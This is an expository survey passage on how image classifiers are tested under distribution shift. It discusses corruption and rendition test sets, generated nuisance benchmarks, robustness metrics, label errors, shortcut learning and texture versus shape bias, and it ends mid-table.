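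If a network labels a photograph correctly but fails on a blurred copy, the blur caused the error. No collection of new photographs can show the cause of an error so directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness relative to ordinary accuracy hardly improved from AlexNet to ResNet. ResNets labelled more of the damaged pictures correctly, but mainly because they were better classifiers in general.

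Computed corruptions are poorly suited to changes of pose and shape, and a network may already have encountered them in training. Developers can apply similar formulas to their training images, as the winners of the ECCV challenge did, and *LAION-C* notes that web-scale data already contains many of these types of corruption.

Another objection is that ImageNet-C makes networks look less robust than they would be in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who point out that the test treats each damaged image as a surprise, even when the same damage occurs many times. The criticism is fair when the damage persists, as with a scratched lens, but not when it is brief and unexpected.

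ImageNet-R varies the style of the picture instead. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes it as 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes with different textures and styles, such as toys. ImageNet's workers were instructed to leave out drawings and paintings, and Recht and colleagues copied this rule for ImageNetV2. ImageNet-R is therefore hard partly because it includes kinds of picture that the original annotators were supposed to exclude.

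Taesiri and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35.4% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, about 40 points lower than on ImageNet. Dünkel and colleagues report 27.3% for another ResNet-50 with a higher ImageNet accuracy, so networks of the same design can give quite different results. They also object that many of the pictures change the object's shape and the perspective along with the style. A toy dog may have a huge head and hardly any legs. If a network fails to recognise it, the cause could be the plush surface or the strange proportions.

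### Turning up one nuisance with an image generator

Dünkel and colleagues generated the CNS-Bench test set to combine the control of ImageNet-C with more natural changes. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps while following a text description. Simply requesting "a bus" and then "a bus in heavy snow" would give only two levels of snow, and the second picture might show a different bus in a different street.

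To set the level of snow gradually, the team worked in four steps:

1. For each ImageNet class, they trained a new "word" that makes the generator produce pictures more like ImageNet's. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures rose from 68% to 74%, which suggests that the match improved but was still imperfect.
2. For each pair of class and nuisance, they trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's weights. Training adjusts the adapter until a request for "bus" gives pictures that lean towards "bus in heavy snow".
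3. They added the adapter to the generator's original weights θ with an adjustable strength s:

   θ* = θ + s · θ_adapter

At s = 0 the picture has no added snow, and a larger s normally gives more. The six levels range from 0 to 2.5. All six pictures start from the same random noise, and the adapter stays off for the first quarter of the steps. Because the early steps largely fix the layout, the result is roughly the same bus in the same place with more and more snow.

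With 100 classes and 14 nuisances, this took 1,400 adapters and about 2,000 hours of training on graphics processors.

At high strengths, the snow may completely hide the bus, or the generator may draw something that is no longer a bus. A classifier should not be penalized for misclassifying these pictures, so the team built a filter from four similarity scores. Two scores use CLIP to compare the picture with the texts "a picture of a bus" and "a picture of a bus in heavy snow". The other two compare the picture with its snow-free version, one using CLIP's image features and the other using those of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The filter removes a picture if two of its scores are low.

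The team tested the filter on generated pictures that people had labelled. It removed 88% of the failed pictures and 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter that used only CLIP's comparison of the picture with the text removed 90% of the failures but also 36% of the good pictures. The good pictures it removed tended to be hard ones, so it made classifiers look more robust than they were.

Of 420,000 generated pictures, 192,168 remained, with 32,028 at each level. People checked 300 of them and found three that did not show the right class. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all 14 nuisances, fell from 91% without any nuisance to 89% at level 1 and 72% at level 2.5. A large DINOv2 network was the most accurate at the highest level, at 86%.

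With several levels, a tester can find the lowest level at which the classifier gets each picture wrong. The tester can also see changes in the ranking of designs that a single average would hide. On painting styles, for example, the standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at low levels and worse at high ones.

However, the levels do not measure the amount of snow or fog. People could clearly see the intended change in only 24% of the pictures at level 1 and 84% at level 2.5. A classifier's accuracy may therefore hold steady at level 1 only because most of the pictures barely changed. There is also no reason to think that level 2 fog is as severe as level 2 cartoon style.

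The filter also introduces a bias, nearly the reverse of ImageNet-A's. It kept only about 46% of the pictures, those in which CLIP and DINOv2 could still detect the object or its resemblance to the original. This probably makes the test too easy. The ResNet-50 that scored 91% on the unchanged pictures scores only 80% on real ImageNet photographs, although the choice of classes may explain some of the difference.

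Dünkel and colleagues avoided filters trained on ImageNet so as not to favour the ImageNet classifiers they were testing. But they also tested classifiers based on CLIP and DINOv2, and some of these lost the least accuracy. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on much more data than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which may fully explain the result. Still, a network's accuracy is likely to be higher on a test set if that network was used to select images it recognises, just as it is lower if the network was used to select images it gets wrong. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated filter would show how large this effect is.

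The generator can also change more than it should. It learned what snow looks like from captioned web pictures, where snow may often come with grey light or mountains, and an adapter could learn these too. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge such confounding factors, and also that a classifier may respond differently to generated pictures than to photographs. One result suggests the generated pictures are realistic enough to be useful. After further training on an equal mix of generated and ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 improved from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R and lost only two points on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence for the snow and fog pictures, because eight of the 14 nuisances are styles modelled on ImageNet-R.

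| Construction | What it isolates | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated collection (ImageNetV2) | Sensitivity to small differences in how people select images | A change in the source from noise in the matching |
| Adversarial filtering (ImageNet-A) | Errors that ResNet-50 makes and other networks often share | Unusual objects from awkward framing |
| Assigned photography (ObjectNet) | Unusual poses, viewpoints and rooms for household objects | Background from clutter and object size |
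| Computed corruption (ImageNet-C) | One kind of damage to an otherwise identical picture | Robustness in general from familiarity with that damage |
| Collected renditions (ImageNet-R) | Recognition of objects outside ordinary photographs | Style from shape and perspective |
| Generated images (CNS-Bench) | A gradual change within roughly the same scene | The nuisance from side effects of the generator and filter |

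## How robustness is calculated from test accuracies

A model's accuracy on shifted images depends on both its general skill and its robustness. ResNet-152, for example, beats AlexNet by 23 points on ImageNetV2, but it also leads by 22 points on ImageNet's own validation images, so its lead on the new images may only reflect that it is a better classifier in general. Researchers use several formulas to separate robustness from general skill, and these can differ on which of two models is more robust.

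### Scoring one pair of models

Suppose model A labels 60% of ordinary images and 46% of shifted images correctly, while model B manages 80% and 64%.

The *absolute drop* is IID accuracy minus shifted accuracy, which is 14 points for A and 16 for B. The *relative drop* is that drop divided by IID accuracy. It is 14/60 = 23% for A and 16/80 = 20% for B, so A loses fewer points but a larger share of its correct answers.

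*Mean corruption error* (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C, uses error rates instead. For each kind of damage c, it adds up the network's error E over the five levels of severity s and divides by AlexNet's total:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mCE is the average of these ratios over all kinds of damage. Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest kinds from dominating the average. For example, with one kind of damage at one level, suppose AlexNet's accuracy is 56% on ordinary images and 40% on damaged ones, so its error rises from 44% to 60%. Then A's mCE is 54/60 = 0.90 and B's is 36/60 = 0.60. The formula ignores accuracy on ordinary images, so B's mCE is lower because B is more accurate in general. Relative mCE instead divides the network's increase in error by AlexNet's increase, which gives 14/16 = 0.88 for A and 16/16 = 1.00 for B.

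Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed *effective robustness*. They plot the IID and shifted accuracies of many standard models, fit a line, and measure how far a model f lies above or below it:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_IID(f)),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with IID accuracy x. If the line predicts 44.2% for model A and 67.1% for model B, then A is 1.8 points better than expected and B is 3.1 points worse.

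| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy | 46% | 64% | B |
| Absolute drop | 14 points | 16 points | A |
| Relative drop | 23% | 20% | B |
| mCE | 0.90 | 0.60 | B |
| Relative mCE | 0.88 | 1.00 | A |
| Effective robustness | +1.8 | −3.1 | A |

B is the better model to install because it is right more often on both kinds of image. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method improves out-of-distribution accuracy by more than a general gain in accuracy would. The absolute drop is a poor substitute because it tends to shrink as accuracy rises. On the line in this example, a standard model drops 15.8 points at 60% IID accuracy, 12.9 points at 80% and 8.9 points at 90%.

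An inaccurate model can also have high effective robustness, because the measure compares it only with models of similar accuracy on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the gain in shifted accuracy over the same network trained without the method being tested. For example, on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

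The team evaluated 204 ImageNet networks and fitted the lines to the 78 that had no special robustness training. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, methods designed to improve robustness raised accuracy little or not at all above what the line predicts. Some networks trained on far more data did better, but the best case on ImageNetV2 only reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Effective robustness to computed corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Results were better on ImageNet-R, where a combination of two augmentation methods reached 11.2 points, so a method's measured benefit depends on the test.

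A single line can also fit the accuracies poorly. On ImageNet-A, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50, the network whose mistakes were used to select the test images.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is useful only if IID accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained each model on one dataset, measured its accuracy on an IID test set and a shifted one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

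Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where small gains are hard to achieve, and the points then follow a straight line much more closely. The line in the example of models A and B has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4 on this scale. For model A, Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.25, subtracting 0.40 gives −0.15, and converting back gives about 44%. (Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, which has a similar shape.)

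The line often fit the data extremely closely. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
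| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by its most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as neural networks. Training on less of the data or stopping early only moved a model along the line. However, R² is this high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. A line can fit such a wide range almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to which of the five best models is most robust.

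Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights θ and goes by the sign of the total, so its accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(acc) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now let a shift multiply the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also push the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

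Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

With thousands of features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ fixed beforehand, so the last term nearly vanishes. All the classifiers then lie on one line with slope α/γ. This requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the shift reverses a cue that was useful in training, such as an object's usual background, the last term can be large and differ between models.

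The linear fit was already poor in some of the 2021 experiments. In Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue from breast-cancer patients, the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training set. Models with 95% IID accuracy scored from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, as the simple model predicts.

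### When better models do worse

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested ten networks on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting point, retraining the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. For nearly all ten, the versions with higher IID accuracy did worse at the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only the versions retrained for ten epochs, because the differences between networks were larger than the effect of the extra epochs. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends for this reason.

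The changes in IID accuracy were small, and the trend was clearest among models trained with an added penalty that makes them rely on different features. Few developers would use such a penalty. But the team found inverse trends of varying strength in four of five other datasets, using only standard training methods. A developer who keeps the model version from the epoch with the best IID accuracy may therefore discard the one that would have worked best on out-of-distribution data.

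Label noise can also reverse the correlation between IID and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images after making the geographic region a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. When they corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every label, the correlation became negative. It stayed positive, though weaker, among networks that had not fitted all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early.

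To fit a wrong label exactly, a network must use some feature that distinguishes that image from similar, correctly labelled ones, and the feature can be an irrelevant detail. The network is then sensitive to details that a distribution shift can change. More data may not help, because it also adds wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with a linear classifier and noisy labels, a larger training set raised IID accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift.

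Few image collections have close to this much label noise. In a similar experiment by Sanyal and colleagues with coloured handwritten digits, the correlation stayed positive at low noise levels. The study shows one way the correlation can become negative, but gives little reason to expect this on ImageNet.

### Groups of images hidden by the average

Even a perfect linear fit describes only average accuracy over a test set. Suppose a weak model labels 60% of 800 shifted images correctly and a strong one labels 80%, but on another 200 images the weak model scores 50% and the strong one 30%. Over all 1,000 images, the strong model scores 70% and the weak one 58%, and these totals don't show that the strong model does worse on the 200.

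Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. For each dataset, they trained between about 700 and 4,200 models and recorded which images each one classified correctly. A program then selected images to make the correlation between IID accuracy and shifted accuracy as negative as possible. The team checked the selection on models that were not used to make it.

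| Shifted test images | Size | Largest group with a correlation below −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 within the selected group. It stayed positive in randomly chosen groups. The effect was weaker but still present when the team selected the group using some network designs and checked it on others.

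A correlation measures how consistently better models do worse on the selected X-rays, but not by how much. If those X-rays, 77% of the total, pull the average down and it still rises, the gain per image on the other 23% must be more than three times the loss per image on the selected group, so the loss may be small. What the selected X-rays have in common is also unclear. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was only slightly more common among them, at 68% compared with 61% overall.

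Wrong labels could produce some of the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that neither general difficulty nor label noise is the cause, since the correlation is near zero on the images that models most often get wrong. This rules out images that nearly every model gets wrong, but not images that weak models get "right" by making the same mistake as the labeller. Relabelling a sample of the selected images would help settle the question.

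In an earlier version of the abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is often an artefact of averaging. In the final version, they write only that it can be. In a related paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and other co-authors go further and argue that a test set that shows this correlation is unsuitable for measuring reliance on misleading cues. This is reasonable advice for building a stress test, but anyone who wants to know how often such cues do harm in practice also needs the datasets in which they seem to do none.

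### Wrong labels at the top of the scale

All these measures treat 100% as a perfect score, which is unattainable if some labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators recheck ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and draw a box around every object that stands out. They found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, a third of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% show no object from any class.

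Other audits give different figures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier estimate that about 20% of labels are wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new annotations with an older relabelling and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to one and 15.7% according to the other. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images, so the ceiling is uncertain by several percentage points.

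If 12% of the labels name something that isn't in the picture, a classifier that always names an object in the picture can score at most 88%. The best networks score about 90% on the original labels, so they must be reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. Volkov and colleagues found that the new labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for networks trained on ImageNet, but by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models. The ImageNet networks had probably learned the labellers' habits, including which object the labellers tended to name when a picture showed several.

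Wrong labels also shrink the measured gap between accurate models. Suppose one model is truly right on 95% of images and another on 99%, so the first makes five times as many errors. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and neither model ever matches a wrong label, they will score 85.5% and 89.1%. On the probit scale, the gap between them shrinks from 0.68 to 0.17. If the shifted test set has more wrong labels than the IID one, even a perfect classifier will score lower on it.

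Wrong labels are the biggest problem in test sets made of images that classifiers get wrong, because a wrong label usually causes a correct answer to be counted as an error. Guo ran 66 networks on ImageNet's validation images and found 1,892 that all of them missed. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the images a hard test set should contain. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the images that all 66 networks missed had wrong labels.

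People can remove many of these label errors by checking the pictures after the filter has run, as was done for ImageNet-A. Guo estimates that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, but the estimate relies on one annotator and has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that CLIP got wrong in all 324 zoomed views. Its builders removed many doubtful pictures, but 32% of those taken from ImageNet still have no correct label. Rescoring these pictures with the new annotations changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point and moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking. So the networks mostly fail on these pictures even when the labels are right.

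*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews every remaining mistake of a few top models and finds a similarly mixed result. These models scored up to about 97% on a subset of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per image. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes were not mistakes, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Label errors can make the best classifiers look worse than they are, but they don't explain all the failures.

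### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital with a new scanner may want to know its classifier's accuracy on the new images before anyone has labelled them. Several methods are designed to estimate that accuracy from the model's outputs alone.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), one of the simplest methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new images, starts from labelled IID images. If the classifier gets 80% of them right, ATC finds the confidence level that 80% of the classifier's answers on them exceed. If 62% of its answers on the new images exceed the same level, the predicted accuracy is 62%.

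Another method compares pairs of models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that when accuracies lie on a line, agreement, the rate at which two networks give the same answer, often does too, with nearly the same slope. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the new images from IID accuracy.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored how well each method ranked the models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, about 0 for a random one and −1 for the reverse. The table shows four of the methods with the best overall results. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered, and COTT compares the model's predictions on the new images with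 the mix of labels in the IID data. The last column gives the number of methods, out of all ten, that exceeded 0.7.

| Shifted test | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with computed damage | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1 |
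| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods did well on synthetic corruptions, which most earlier studies had used to test them, but much worse on many natural shifts. The highest scores are also less impressive than they look, because on ImageNetV2, IID accuracy alone predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly. A method that ranks the models correctly there adds very little. Yu and colleagues did not include IID accuracy as a baseline among their ten methods.

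The methods tend to fail where the line fails, as on Camelyon17, and where the test images contradict a strong cue in the training data. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, most blond people are women, and networks trained on it confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence will then overestimate accuracy. To check that the misleading cue caused the failures, and not just the narrowness of the group, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single classes of PACS, which had no such cue, and found average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

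Some of the low counts in the last column are due to how the methods were scored. Meta-distribution energy, one of the ten methods, had a correlation of −0.83 on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures and negative correlations on most other tests. A score that reliably ranks models backwards is still informative because the user can reverse it. But a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good estimate. A method could rank every model correctly and still overstate each one's accuracy by 20 points, which would be little help to a hospital deciding whether to trust its only classifier.

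## Why classifiers learn features that fail on unusual images

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training pictures, so the network learns any cue that helps predict their labels, even one that has nothing to do with the object. For example, the networks that mislabelled blond men had learned from celebrity portraits to treat a woman's face as evidence of blond hair. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

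### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a training set contains 500 photographs of buses, 475 on roads and 25 parked beside water, and 500 photographs of boats, 475 on water and 25 on trailers on land. The background predicts the class correctly in 95% of the photographs. The object's shape predicts it in all of them, but is harder to learn because buses and boats come in many forms and face in many directions.

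A very simple classifier shows what happens. Let y be +1 for a bus and −1 for a boat, and let the background feature b be +1 for land and −1 for water. The shape feature s always has the right sign, but the untrained network detects it only faintly, so its value is 0.1y. The classifier computes

f = w_b · b + w_s · s

and answers "bus" if f is positive. Its loss on each picture is log(1 + exp(−y·f)). Training increases each weight in proportion to how steeply the average loss falls as that weight grows. When both weights are zero, these slopes are

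background: ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45
shape: ½ × 0.1 = 0.05.

The background weight therefore grows nine times as fast at first. If it reaches the best value it can have on its own, ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. The slope for shape falls from 0.05 to 0.0095, because the classifier now gets most pictures right and those pictures produce little error. The shape weight then grows only about a fifth as fast as it did at the start.

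A classifier that stops training at this point scores 95% on an IID test set but mislabels every bus beside water. With more training, the shape weight in this example would keep growing until the classifier labelled the exceptions correctly too. A real network can instead memorise the 50 exceptions by some irrelevant detail, which doesn't help it classify a new bus beside water.

Even a classifier that has learned both cues can fail when a bus is both beside water and on its side, because the two changes together can leave the correct class without the highest score.

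Using the background is often sensible. In thick fog, the road may be the best evidence of what an object is, and a classifier that uses both the object and its background will make fewer errors as long as new images come from the same source. Using the background becomes a weakness only when the relation between background and object changes.

A network can classify many ImageNet images correctly without using an object's overall shape. BagNets examine small windows of an image separately and add up the evidence, so they have no information about how distant parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that BagNets reach 61% accuracy on ImageNet with windows of 33 by 33 pixels and 41% with windows of 9 by 9. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

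Which cues are useful also depends on the images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, trained ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, then removed one kind of information at a time. Performance suffered most from breaking up shapes on everyday photographs and from removing colour on medical images. Smoothing out texture did more harm on satellite images than on the other two. Because the network design stayed the same, the differences must come largely from the data. Many satellite classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns without a fixed outline.

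### Simplicity bias

Networks can fail to learn a harder cue even when it is perfectly reliable. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, the team shuffled the digits between test pictures, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference, because the networks had learned to read the digit but nothing useful about cars and trucks.

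This preference for simple cues is called simplicity bias. It is usually an advantage, since a simple rule is more likely to hold on new pictures than a complicated one that fits the same data. But the cue that is simplest for a network may be one that a person would consider incidental. For "boat", a patch of blue at the bottom of the picture is a much simpler cue than a hull, which may face in any direction. The experiment shows that a network can ignore a reliable cue completely, but digits and vehicles differ in difficulty by an extreme amount, so it doesn't show how often this happens in photographs where the cues are closer in difficulty.

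### Underspecification

In the example of buses and boats, suppose that every bus is on land and every boat is on water. A classifier that uses only shape and one that uses only background would both score 100% on the training and IID test sets, and only an unusual image, such as a bus beside water, could tell them apart. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training procedure can produce different classifiers that are equally accurate on IID data, and that data doesn't determine which one the developer will get.

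The team trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting points. Accuracy on ordinary test images had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it was about 2.4 points, so the starting point could easily matter more there than many robustness methods do. On ObjectNet it was only about 0.2 points, so the starting point evidently explains little of the average drop in accuracy on that dataset's odd poses and rooms.

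The Camelyon17 models, which differed widely at the new hospital despite similar IID accuracy, are a more serious case.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested how much ImageNet classifiers use the background. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and musical instrument, and separated each object from its background. They then pasted a dog, for example, onto the background of another dog picture or of a picture from a random class.

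Comparing these two pasted pictures is better than comparing either one with the original photograph, because both contain the same dog and the same traces of cutting and pasting. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the background. The team calls this difference the background gap. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, which fits the earlier finding that better classifiers usually do better on shifted images too.

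The team also trained networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks identified about 40–50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the class, though a network trained on complete pictures may not use all of it.

For up to 88% of the objects, researchers could find a background that made the network mislabel the picture. They tried many backgrounds on each object and counted the object if any one of them caused an error, so the 88% is a worst case, like the errors found by an adversarial search. An ordinary photo of a dog in an odd place would cause an error much less often.

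### Rotating the object

Alcorn and colleagues tested the effect of pose by rendering 3D models from every direction. Inception-v3 misclassified objects in about 97% of all possible poses, even though it easily recognised them in their usual positions. AlexNet also missed 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 missed, and ResNet-50 missed 99.4%. The detector YOLOv3, trained on a different collection of photographs, missed 75.5%.

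Both figures are less dramatic than they look. The 97% counts every pose equally, including views from directly underneath, which hardly anyone photographs, and some poses that people might find hard to recognize. A network that fails in nearly all poses will also fail in nearly all the poses that another network missed, even if the two have learned different features.

Classifiers can also fail without relying on a shortcut like the misleading background in the example of buses and boats. A classifier that can't recognise an upside-down bus may have learned good features of upright buses, but nothing in its training required it to learn others. Adding pictures of upside-down buses to the training set would fix that gap, but possibly only for buses. When Alcorn and colleagues added poses that had caused errors to AlexNet's training set, it learned to recognise the same 3D models in odd poses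 but improved little on 3D models it had not trained on.

People can use shading to work out the 3D form of an object they see from an odd angle. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks do too. They rendered 3D computer models of 100 objects from ten categories, including elephants, birds and mugs, at 12 angles each. They then covered each object with the surface pattern of another, such as an elephant with the pattern of butterfly wings. One version of each picture kept the shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, and another was a flat cut-out with the same outline.

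In typical views, from the front or side, people named 95% of the shapes correctly with or without shading. In unusual views, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Shading raised the accuracy of five networks by an average of 12 points in typical views and 8 points in unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to reconstruct the object in three dimensions, while networks use it as one more surface pattern, which helps most when it resembles patterns in the training pictures.

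The human result in this comparison is weaker than it seems, because people already scored 95% on typical views and had little room to improve. Networks averaged only 46% even with shading, so their result doesn't have this problem. It is reasonable evidence that networks don't use shading to help with unfamiliar views in particular.

### When shape and texture disagree

The best-known claim about shortcuts concerns texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One picture showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks chose among 16 categories, and the team counted only answers that matched one of the two cues:

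shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%. The team then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so texture no longer predicted the class. This model chose the shape 81% of the time, which shows that a convolutional network can learn to favour shape with suitable training data.

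Burgert and colleagues make three objections to the test pictures and the procedure. First, style transfer copies more than texture, so a picture of an aeroplane in the "texture" of a clock contains recognisable pieces of clock. Second, it spreads this material over the background, which gives more evidence for the clock than for the aeroplane. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have biased them towards shape.

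Cutler and colleagues' pictures largely avoid the first two problems. Their textures come from close-ups of a surface and cover only the object, which stands on a black background. By the same formula, 44% of ResNet-50's counted answers matched the texture when the picture showed only the object's outline, and 31% did when it included shading, compared with 78% in the style-transfer experiment. So the measured bias depends heavily on how experimenters make the pictures.

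Some of this drop may come from weak textures instead of a fairer test, because a network can't classify an image by a texture that doesn't identify the object. The categories include bathtubs, mugs and phones, whose surfaces are often smooth and plain. Even people told to name the texture got it right only 56% of the time in the pictures without shading.

The formula also leaves out the cases where a network gets both cues wrong. On the flat cut-outs, the five networks averaged 35% correct by shape and 27% by texture, so 38% of their answers matched neither. People told to name the shape got 87% right. The tasks differ, since a network can't be given that instruction, but even if every texture answer counted as a shape answer, the networks would reach only 62%. Their preference for texture therefore can't fully explain their poor performance on shape.

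Training on repainted photographs also made much less difference on the cut-outs. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs had a texture bias of 42%, compared with 44% for the ordinary network. The network that reached a shape bias of 81% trained only on repainted pictures, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, repainting uses the same kind of style transfer that produced the original test pictures, and a network could learn to ignore the traces of that process without learning more about shape.

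### Removing one cue at a time

Conflicting cues show which one a network prefers. Burgert and colleagues wanted to know which ones it needs. They therefore took ordinary photographs and suppressed a single cue in each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
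- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names, which avoids the problem with icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks retained.

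| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
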